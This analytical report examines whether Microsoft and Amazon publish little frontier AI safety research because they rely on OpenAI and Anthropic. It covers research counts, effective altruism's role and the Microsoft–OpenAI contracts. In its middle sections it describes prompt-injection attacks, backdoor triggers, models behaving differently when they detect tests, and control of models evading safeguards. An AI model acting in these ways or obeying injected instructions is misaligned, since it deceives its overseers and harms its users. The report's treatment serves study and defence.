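# Microsoft's and Amazon's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic for frontier safety research

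## The question and the background needed to answer it

Microsoft and Amazon are two of the largest sellers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Both appear to publish little alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Neither company has many known ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members took up the risks of advanced AI years before most of the industry did. Microsoft and Amazon may have had little reason to do this research because they built much of their AI business on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which did safety research on those models themselves. If so, the two companies' small output does not show that alignment research only happens where people from the effective altruism movement do it or pay for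 it.

The partner labs in this report are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They are separate companies whose models Microsoft or Amazon hosts, sells or builds into products. Microsoft and Amazon are much older and broader firms, and each runs one of the biggest cloud computing services, through which it rents out computing power and sells access to AI models. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI dates from 2019. Amazon's with Anthropic dates from 2023, and by December of that year Fortune (2023) was mentioning the two partnerships together. In a 2023 statement to the UK government about its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that for frontier models specifically it "works closely with OpenAI", but it did not say that it left the research to OpenAI.

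The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked both partner labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, in the top three, along with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It also credited Anthropic with substantial investment in technical safety research. The institute has itself funded AI safety work, so its grades probably lean towards what people worried about catastrophe think a company should do.

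### What counts as safety research

"Safety" covers several sorts of work at an AI company, and a company can do a lot of one and hardly any of another.

Alignment research includes attempts to catch a model pursuing something its makers did not intend. Readers commenting on Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) argued over one such experiment, in which four teams tried to identify a model's hidden objective. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an outside customer would, and it failed to find the objective. One commenter thought the experiment too artificial to prove much. Still, the fourth team's failure is relevant to any company that resells another company's model, because the reseller can study that model only as far as the terms of access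 allow.

Much alignment research is closer to everyday engineering. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts as alignment the further training that developers give a model after its main training run. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF makes a chatbot better behaved and easier to sell. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 complains that the work in the company's RLHF papers differed very little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have done. If that is right, a company with no interest in catastrophic risk may still do some alignment research.

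Frontier safety research includes alignment research and research on testing for, and guarding against, severe harm from the most capable models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney et al., 2024) uses a similar boundary, covering technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks. One example outside alignment is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could, say, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, dates the arrival of these evaluations to around 2022 and 2023, with two specialist organisations (ARC Evals and Apollo Research) and pre-release tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

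Product safety work is about a particular product or service. It includes filters (typically, one that screens a chatbot's replies for toxic language), privacy and fairness checks, usage rules, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the product misbehave in order to fix it. Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a general risk programme for its models and systems, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) deals with capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. However, publishing a governance framework, which is a procedure for managing risk, is not the same as doing research.

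Product safety work is no less important than frontier safety research. Strauss and colleagues think companies neglect what happens after release, and found that only 4% of the corporate papers in their sample dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. But the claim about effective altruism concerns frontier safety research, so a firm's record on filters cannot settle it.

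### Effective altruism and its early interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott describe it as a philanthropic movement with advocates among philosophers and technology entrepreneurs, and study its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. The movement is fairly small. Introducing an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Wiblin says that "effective giving" moved about $1.8 billion in the previous year and that just over 10,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income.

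The movement's way of choosing causes explains why its members came to AI early. They ask how much is at stake and how few people are already working on a problem. A catastrophe from advanced AI would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, and in the early 2010s hardly anybody was working to prevent one, so an extra researcher or an extra dollar looked as if it would go far. None of this required AI to be impressive yet. Matthews, then a journalist, went to an EA conference in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and found most of the conversation taken up with AI. He wrote an article worrying that the movement had lost its way, which he now regards as a serious mistake. Among the people he met there were Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety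 research group Redwood Research. (Matthews now works for the movement's largest AI safety funder, as he tells his readers.)

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent $1.19 million on technical safety in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Most of the 2017 money was a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's annual spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, and around 2023 government funding for the whole field overtook philanthropic funding. Much of the field's training, funding and publishing took place outside universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls a parallel universe for creating knowledge. The paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruist ideas as foundational to the field, and finds that the field's members are spread throughout the technology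 industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have EA ties, meaning staff, founders, board members or funders with a documented connection to effective altruism. OpenAI received a grant from such a funder. At Anthropic, according to one commenter on Matthews's essay, most of the co-founders and many early employees were deeply involved in EA or the neighbouring rationalist community. Microsoft was founded in 1975 and Amazon in 1994, long before the EA movement existed.

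### The inference, and who has argued for it

The inference at issue is that because developers with many EA ties do a lot of frontier safety research and those with few do little, the research depends on EA people and money and would mostly not have happened without them.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a piece of fiction, comes closest to a full account of how AI might have developed without OpenAI and Anthropic. It imagines a world in which neither company existed and nobody ever worried about advanced AI. Google's researchers, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs lead the field. Their cloud businesses sell language models as plain infrastructure and leave guardrails to the customer. Some safety work appears as a by-product of running the systems, and a few labs eventually pay for research on keeping models to their objectives because misbehaving models cause costly downtime. The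 essay ends with an admission that none of this is evidence, but it is still useful because it is specific about what Microsoft would do if left to itself.

*AI Safety in China* applies the same reasoning to a country. It gives a rough guess, now some years old, that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, mostly expatriates and mostly effective altruists. Even with an exact number, it would be hard to attribute the gap to effective altruism, because Chinese AI developers differ from American ones in so many other ways.

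On the other side, a commenter called Henry argued under Matthews's essay that any organisation wanting to sell a reliable AI product would have strong reasons to do this work. He said customers do not want a black box, so companies would have paid for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) without any prompting from the movement. Another commenter replied with a rough count of interpretability citations, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first, OpenAI some way behind, and everyone else far behind that. This is a decent reply, because if ordinary commercial demand were enough, one would expect more firms to show up in the count. But the top three firms also train some of the most powerful models in the world, so we cannot tell from the count whether their EA ties or their models made the difference.

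The answer also has to account for university research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that people outside the AI safety movement already do much of the relevant work. A commenter on the piece replies that research with other aims will probably not help much with the core problems. Much of this disagreement is about which research to count as safety research.

### How a third factor could mislead

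Suppose several households on a street own no cookbooks and never cook, in both cases because they live above a restaurant and eat there every night at a discount. A visitor who didn't know about the restaurant might conclude that people need cookbooks in order to cook. The restaurant is a confounder, a third factor linked to both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which can make the two seem causally related when they are not. Nobody will find out whether these people could cook without a cookbook until the restaurant closes.

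The reliance explanation is that Microsoft and Amazon publish little frontier safety research because their partner labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, supply both the frontier models and the safety work on them. To be a confounder in the strict sense, reliance must also help explain why the two firms have so few EA ties. It plausibly does, because people who want to study the most dangerous models go where those models are. In a forum discussion from around 2023, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, the original poster remarks that safety people pay far more attention to OpenAI than to Microsoft because OpenAI is much better at making powerful models. He thought this was a mistake, since Microsoft's decisions about release might matter just as much. Even if reliance had no effect on who works where, it would still be a rival explanation for the lack of published research, and the two firms would still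 be weak evidence for the inference.

Reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic is one of three possible explanations for why Microsoft and Amazon do little frontier safety research. The second is the inference under examination, that they do little because they have few EA ties. The third is company culture and commercial priorities. On this account, Microsoft and Amazon fund whatever research helps the business, and would do so whoever built the models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared a decade of papers from six large technology firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, and found that the firms concentrated on quite different parts of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are also under commercial pressure. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that their investment in safety roles appears negligible compared with what they spend on making models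 more powerful.

### What should happen when the firms build their own models

All three explanations fit the facts while Microsoft and Amazon depend on partner labs, but they have different implications once a firm trains its own frontier models. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. By June 2026 the company was building in-house frontier models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

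If reliance was the reason for the silence, a firm's frontier safety research should grow as its in-house models approach the frontier, whether or not it hires anyone with EA ties. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* similarly calls OpenAI's growing output of safety research rational behaviour for a company with increasingly powerful models. The same data show a downward trend at Anthropic, which has both powerful models and plenty of EA ties, so neither factor seems to guarantee growth. The growth might also take a while. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be several years before the company was fully on the path to frontier research of its own, so a thin record in the first year or two would be only weak evidence against reliance.

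If the firm did little of this research because it lacked EA ties, the research should stay scarce even after the firm has frontier models, unless people from the movement arrive or its funders pay for the work. This prediction is hard to check because Microsoft's new team already includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and someone who learned the subject at Anthropic may bring the movement's priorities to Microsoft without ever having called themselves an effective altruist.

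If culture and commercial priorities determine how much safety research Microsoft and Amazon do, that research should grow only where it is commercially useful. Such growth can be fast, as it was for RLHF. In a keyword count, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across machine learning. If Microsoft or Amazon published more papers on commercially useful techniques like this, the increase would fit the commercial and reliance explanations equally well. Published research on severe harms, with no obvious product use, would be better evidence for reliance, particularly if the researchers had not come from the partner labs.

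A continued shortage of papers would be more ambiguous, because a firm with its own frontier models might do a good deal of safety research and publish almost none of it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to look for, or not to publicise, findings that could hurt their products. CSET notes that firms may also hold back work that will become valuable intellectual property.

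## How much frontier safety research Microsoft and Amazon publish

Microsoft publishes a lot of research on AI safety in the broad sense but, as far as outside counts show, rather little of the frontier safety research at issue in the argument about effective altruism. Amazon is harder to place because most counts of safety papers by company leave it out. The size of the shortfall at both firms depends heavily on the definition of safety used.

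### From the widest definition to the narrowest

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at CSET, a Georgetown research centre. According to ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics last updated in December 2024, Microsoft produced 326 AI safety articles and Amazon produced 194. Meta produced 124, and the company at the top of the list produced 363. By these counts alone, neither Microsoft nor Amazon has been silent on AI safety.

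ETO's definition is very broad, though. The prominent clusters of work in its *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. This research is useful, but a bank could apply most of it to a credit-scoring program. We can learn little from it about whether anyone at Microsoft or Amazon studies what a very capable model might do against its developers' wishes.

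Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses a much narrower definition. It covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, and excludes misuse, policy, general capability testing and most work on products. The review lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon appear under "Other labs", with a few remarks on how good their models are and no safety outputs.

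That zero is a bit too harsh. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it. Elsewhere in the review, they name Microsoft Research among the funders of unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Coefficient Giving, the effective altruism movement's largest AI safety funder, paid for the review, and people close to the movement helped decide what belonged on the list. That doesn't make the list wrong, but it does make it weaker evidence on whether anyone outside the movement does the work.

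Strauss and colleagues used a definition of safety research between ETO's and Arb's in breadth. They started with 9,439 generative AI papers that came out between January 2020 and March 2025 and had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They kept about half after searching for words such as "safety", "security" and "testing", then used an OpenAI model to select 1,178 of those based on their titles and abstracts. The categories include alignment and interpretability, but also ethics and bias, and privacy and security. Each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so one with two of ten authors is credited with a fifth of the paper.

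By that measure, Microsoft wrote 369 generative AI papers on all subjects, nearly six times as many as either OpenAI (64) or Anthropic (62), so it does not generally keep its research to itself. Its safety research seems to have had less influence than theirs, however. Strauss and colleagues credit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with far more safety citations than any of the universities, and they do not include Microsoft in that group.

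The method somewhat favours OpenAI and Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues collected papers and research posts from those labs' websites but found Microsoft's work only through a public database of publications, so they would have missed a Microsoft finding that appeared only on a company blog. They chose institutions for "significant research contributions in the field", and Amazon evidently did not qualify.

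These definitions classify some studies differently. ETO and Strauss and colleagues both count research on gender bias in chatbots as safety research, but Arb would not. Strauss and colleagues also count research on stopping hidden instructions in an email from hijacking an AI assistant, which they class as privacy and security, but Arb would probably exclude it as misuse research. Research on whether models behave differently when they notice they are being tested should count under all of these definitions. Microsoft has recently worked on both hidden instructions and test-aware models, but much more on hidden instructions.

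### Counts that leave the two firms out

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most recent large count, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, with fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. The write-up gives no totals for Microsoft or Amazon.

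Microsoft and Amazon may still well have written some of the papers. The tally by organisation relies on a hand-picked list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and only about 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to anything on the list. The other 1,700 or so came from elsewhere. About a third of all the safety papers deal with adversarial robustness, red teaming or safeguards, subjects on which Microsoft is active.

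Five of the nine safety papers at these conferences in 2019 had a listed organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. So most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, although many of them may work on topics that people worried about catastrophe would consider marginal. The count excludes blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where a large part of the dedicated field publishes.

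*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is older and smaller. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability. They chose these companies as arguably the leading developers, judging by training run size, citations and chatbot quality. In a footnote, they say Microsoft, Meta and the rest of Google would also be relevant by some of the same criteria, but they don't mention Amazon.

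Delaney and his co-authors made this choice because they thought the leading developers were best placed to do safety research and that it was most relevant to them. This is close to the reliance explanation. If safety research belongs with whoever trains the strongest models, it isn't odd to leave out a company that mostly sells other developers' models. But a count that starts from this assumption can't be used as evidence for it.

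Organizations that grade AI companies have made similar choices. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies for its July 2026 index, and one of its 37 indicators is technical safety research. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the nine, although Mistral and DeepSeek are, both with failing grades. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices, did include Microsoft. As of July 2025, it gave Microsoft 15% for "boosting safety research", compared with 68% for Anthropic, 56% for DeepMind, 37% for OpenAI and 28% for Meta. Microsoft scored 2% or less in every other category. These percentages are one site's judgement and reflect a strong interest in catastrophic risk, but the same companies are ahead on Arb's list.

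It is plausible that Amazon also publishes little frontier safety research, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for Microsoft. ETO's count of 194 articles shows that Amazon's researchers publish on safety in the wide sense, while Arb's empty entry suggests that they publish little or nothing in the narrow sense. AI Lab Watch did not score the company. A company's absence from a count is weak evidence that it has no research to include, especially when the count began with the developers of the strongest models.

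### Size and unpublished work

In 2023, Microsoft expanded the group responsible for the safety of its AI products from 350 people to 400, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). More than half of them did this work full-time, and some of those added already worked at Microsoft. The total looks large because Microsoft is large, but 400 people are only roughly 0.2% of its staff of more than 200,000.

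That percentage has limited meaning because Microsoft also makes office software and games consoles, and most of its employees don't work on AI. The specialist labs also devote a small share of their staff to safety. Arb Research puts the safety team at less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five labs it compares.

A better objection is that few of the 400 may have been doing research. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complains in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft* that a large part of Microsoft's responsible AI team does basic quality control. Its examples include an Excel add-in that helps users check AI-written code and a study of when programmers find code suggestions most helpful. The group sees nothing wrong with such work but thinks it sounds more like "market research" than safety research. The complaint seems right about those examples, but it does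 not fit everything Microsoft has done since.

Some safety research is never published. Besides commercial reasons, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists the risk that foreign governments could learn from the work and the fact that sometimes nobody wants to write a paper. Microsoft has published hundreds of generative AI papers, so a blanket policy of secrecy is unlikely, but it could still be more guarded about safety findings than about others. Strauss and colleagues also found that Microsoft's generative AI publications fell markedly between 2023 and 2024, as did those of Google DeepMind and several universities.

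The counts also omit some of the partner labs' work. Arb Research observes that OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the documents released with a new model that describe its testing. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their data. Since the company that trains a model normally writes its system card, including them would probably widen the gap between OpenAI and a firm that mainly resells models.

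### What Microsoft's researchers have found

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is the fullest recent account of the company's work. Most of it covers the rules, reviews and tools that Microsoft uses to manage its products. Between July 2025 and June 2026 Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and its staff supported more than 450 further reviews of sensitive uses. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Research takes up about three of the report's sixty pages. These proportions agree with what the outside counts suggest about where the effort goes, though page counts are a crude measure and companies write such reports largely to reassure customers and regulators.

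Two of the projects in those three pages are close to the centre of frontier safety research. One looked at reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Microsoft reports that these models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. They were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical or free of consequences.

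This matters because almost every safety claim about a model depends on tests. People usually worry that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Microsoft's result partly raises the opposite concern, because a model that is more willing to help with something harmful when the stakes seem imaginary could look worse in an artificial test than in use. An attacker could also exploit this simply by telling the model that nothing is real. In either case the test is misleading, which is as much a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic as for Microsoft.

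The other project was about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that stay dormant until the model meets a particular trigger phrase. They are hard to find because a person checking the model knows neither the phrase nor the behaviour. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger can be enough to set the behaviour off. If the phrase is "deploy", for instance, "dep" may work. This should make the search easier, since the checker may need to guess only part of the phrase. The researchers then built a scanner that helps identify possible triggers in many models.

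Backdoor detection can count as either security or alignment research, because checking a model for sabotage is nearly the same task as checking it for concealed aims. Microsoft hosts models from many developers and would want to know whether any contain backdoors, which it can't find out simply by asking the people who trained them. This research therefore fits the commercial explanation well, and it shows that a firm can have good business reasons to study hidden behaviour in models without any push from effective altruism.

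Most of Microsoft's other technical safety work deals with prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads the text may follow them as though they came from its user. Microsoft and academic partners developed TaskTracker, which detects these attacks by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 participants tried to trick a simulated email assistant, and it released the over 200,000 attack prompts they submitted as a dataset.

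TaskTracker examines a model's activations, which ordinary customers cannot access, so it requires an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), an in-house model, or a partner's model under unusually generous terms. In these summaries, Microsoft does not name the models its researchers used for TaskTracker, the backdoor scanner, or the study of test awareness. The names matter because the reliance explanation would look different if Microsoft had been doing its alignment research on OpenAI's models.

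The remaining research is further from frontier safety. Microsoft's researchers identified "AI recommendation poisoning", in which a link, often behind a button offering an AI summary, carries a hidden instruction to favour certain products or sources in later answers. They also found an association between using generative AI for a task at work and people's sense that they were thinking less critically. The Center for AI Policy could reasonably class that study as close to its examples of market research, though it concerns a real harm.

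Safety research is hard to separate from engineering in the products themselves. Microsoft sells a feature called Task Adherence, which compares an AI agent's planned actions with what the user and the developer intended before the agent carries them out. If the two don't match, the developer can block the action or call in a human. The field of AI control studies a related problem: how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to get around its safeguards. Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* are about control, and Delaney, Guest and Williams found none on it from the three companies they studied. Microsoft's feature is not quite the same as control, because it doesn't assume a hostile model, but it is related work that a count of papers would not include.

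Strauss and colleagues, who care most about what happens after release, rate this sort of work more highly than Arb does. They name Microsoft's research on red teaming and mitigations as a notable exception to the general neglect of deployed systems. One paper they cite draws lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products, which only a company with many products could do.

Microsoft also has at least one research group whose remit includes frontier safety. Microsoft says in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it set up a lab called AI Frontiers to work on the capability, efficiency and safety of AI systems. The first two aims have much more obvious commercial value than safety. The lab's work is separate from the testing of Microsoft's MAI models.

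### Research that Microsoft pays for or shares

Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that testing for threats to national security and large-scale public safety must be done jointly with governments, because bodies such as the American centre and the UK's AI Security Institute have expertise that nobody else has. Microsoft has research agreements with both, and with government bodies in Australia and Singapore. Its work with the American centre covers prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and its work with the British institute covers cybersecurity and the reliability of AI agents.

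The argument about expertise is fair, since a software company should not be expected to know the details of nuclear or biological weapons. But it does not fully explain the difference between Microsoft and the partner labs, which also work with governments yet publish many severe-risk tests of their own. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research autonomously or scheme against their developers, and OpenAI with comparatively broad risk assessment.

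Microsoft also funds outside researchers. In 2026 it launched the External Red Team Alliance, which provides unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security. In counts based on authors' affiliations, most of the credit for any resulting papers will go to the universities. A company interested only in fixing its own products would probably have attached more conditions to the grants.

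Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop and deploy frontier models. It has helped write best practices for evaluating and reducing biosecurity risks, cybersecurity risks and harmful behaviour by AI systems. Members also share information about risks under an agreement they announced in 2025. Microsoft has contributed to the forum's grants for laboratory experiments on how a biological attack might happen and how well safeguards would work.

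Those grants are the clearest case in the 2026 report of Microsoft paying for severe-harm research that has no obvious use in a product. Microsoft gave alongside the forum's other members and does not say how much it contributed. The grants show that a firm with few EA ties will help fund such research when the industry does it together, though Microsoft might not have started it alone.

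## What Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allow and forbid

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most intellectual work. The contract also gave Microsoft broad rights to use OpenAI's models. The ban might explain why Microsoft published so little frontier safety research, since a company has less reason to study how to control something it is not allowed to build. The usage rights weaken that explanation, because Microsoft held copies of at least some of OpenAI's models and could perhaps have studied those.

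Much of what the public knows about Microsoft's contract with OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The exhibits include emails, depositions and the original 36-page contract from 2019, as techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) noted. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents before the trial, warns that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

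### The 2019 deal and the AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply the company's cloud computing. OpenAI announced that the licence would cover only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through later versions of the deal. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built such a system, Microsoft would lose access to future models.

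According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. It was a safety measure of a sort, but it would have taken the most powerful models away from Microsoft without giving it any safety work to do. A company that expects to lose its rights to AGI has little commercial reason to pay for research on controlling it. This probably mattered little to Microsoft in 2019, when few people took the clause seriously. Years later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still dismissing talk of imminent AGI as hype.

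When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a second test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board judged that its technology could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* puts that figure at around $100 billion. The technology only had to be capable of earning that much, and Microsoft had to approve how this was calculated. This is a rather odd trigger for a safety measure, because a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack long before it could earn $100 billion.

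The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a say in OpenAI's major decisions, which needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%. But the decisions GeekWire lists are corporate ones, such as changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had no seat on the board. In court, Nadella maintained that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). As a defendant, he had an interest in saying so. Still, none of the approval rights in the exhibits would have let Microsoft decide how OpenAI tested its models or what safety research it did.

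### Why Microsoft accepted the dependence

Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, wanted the company to build its own models from the start, according to Nadella's deposition. But in June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Scott and Nadella concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

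Concern about advanced AI does not seem to have played much part in this. In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, emailed colleagues that he had proposed a collaboration with OpenAI on extending human intellect. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to beat people at the video game Dota 2 to show how AI could crush humans, in line with Musk's interest in persuading everyone to worry about AI. One email is thin evidence about the culture of a company as large as Microsoft, but it suggests that a senior researcher there knew about the worries that had helped create OpenAI and did not find them a good guide to what to work on.

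Nadella's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that the reliance was deliberate. He told the court that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and taking on a massive dependency. He also wanted Microsoft to have access to the resulting intellectual property and to keep building its own knowledge.

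Nadella's testimony fits the reliance explanation well, but he was talking about developing the technology in general. It is reasonable to suppose that this included safety research, because a lab that trains a model has to do at least some work on making it behave as intended. But a company can buy a model from another company and still do its own safety research, and nothing in the testimony shows that Microsoft's leaders decided to leave that research to OpenAI.

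### What the ban and the compute cap covered

Press accounts of the ban differ slightly. Goldman and Kahn write that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal's sources said Microsoft was barred from developing AGI until 2030. Research is a broader term than development, so the exact wording could matter. But under either version, the ban seems unlikely to have covered work such as checking whether an existing model has a hidden objective.

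The compute cap limited how much computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Computation roughly predicts how capable a model will be, so a cap keeps a company away from the frontier without requiring agreement on what AGI is. Goldman and Kahn don't give the size of the cap. They describe it in calculations per second, which measures a computer's speed, although a limit on training would more naturally count total calculations. Without the figure, outsiders cannot work out how far Microsoft had to stay behind OpenAI.

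Soon after Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, Holmes reported in *Meet MAI-1* that the company was training an in-house model large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If that was right, the cap allowed Microsoft to train models fairly close to the frontier of the time. Suleyman still told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Both could be true, since a cap that was generous when the companies agreed on it would have become more restrictive as the leading labs trained larger models.

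### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of their new agreement on October 28, 2025. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of independent experts must verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032 and include models that OpenAI builds after AGI.

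The only remaining compute limit applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it. The resulting models are then subject to "compute thresholds". The companies gave no numbers but said the thresholds are well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. They announced no such limit on models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology.

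This gives Microsoft a reason to train models from scratch, which is what Suleyman's team set out to do. Unlike an adapted OpenAI model, a model trained from scratch doesn't inherit any safety training from OpenAI, so Microsoft would have to do that training itself. The reliance explanation therefore predicts that Microsoft's safety research should grow if it builds models this way.

Microsoft's rights to models after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This is the only mention of safety among the listed terms, and neither company defined the phrase. It might mean that Microsoft must have certain protections in place before it gets such a model, which would give Microsoft real safety work to do. It might instead mean that OpenAI may build restrictions into the models it hands over, in which case OpenAI would do that work. The summary does not name anyone to decide what is appropriate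 or to check that the guardrails exist.

Microsoft's rights to research are narrower and end sooner. Research IP means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to these until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. An AI company's most capable model may well be one that it hasn't released, and perhaps never will. If the panel verified AGI before 2030, Microsoft would therefore lose its rights to the models that safety researchers might most want to examine, just when examining them became most urgent.

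The agreement also allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. The companies listed this as a change, which suggests that the earlier contract restricted such releases. If it did, Microsoft's exclusive rights may have made it harder for outside researchers to study OpenAI's models closely, regardless of how Microsoft used its own access.

### April 2026 and the end of the AGI clause

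Six months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms.

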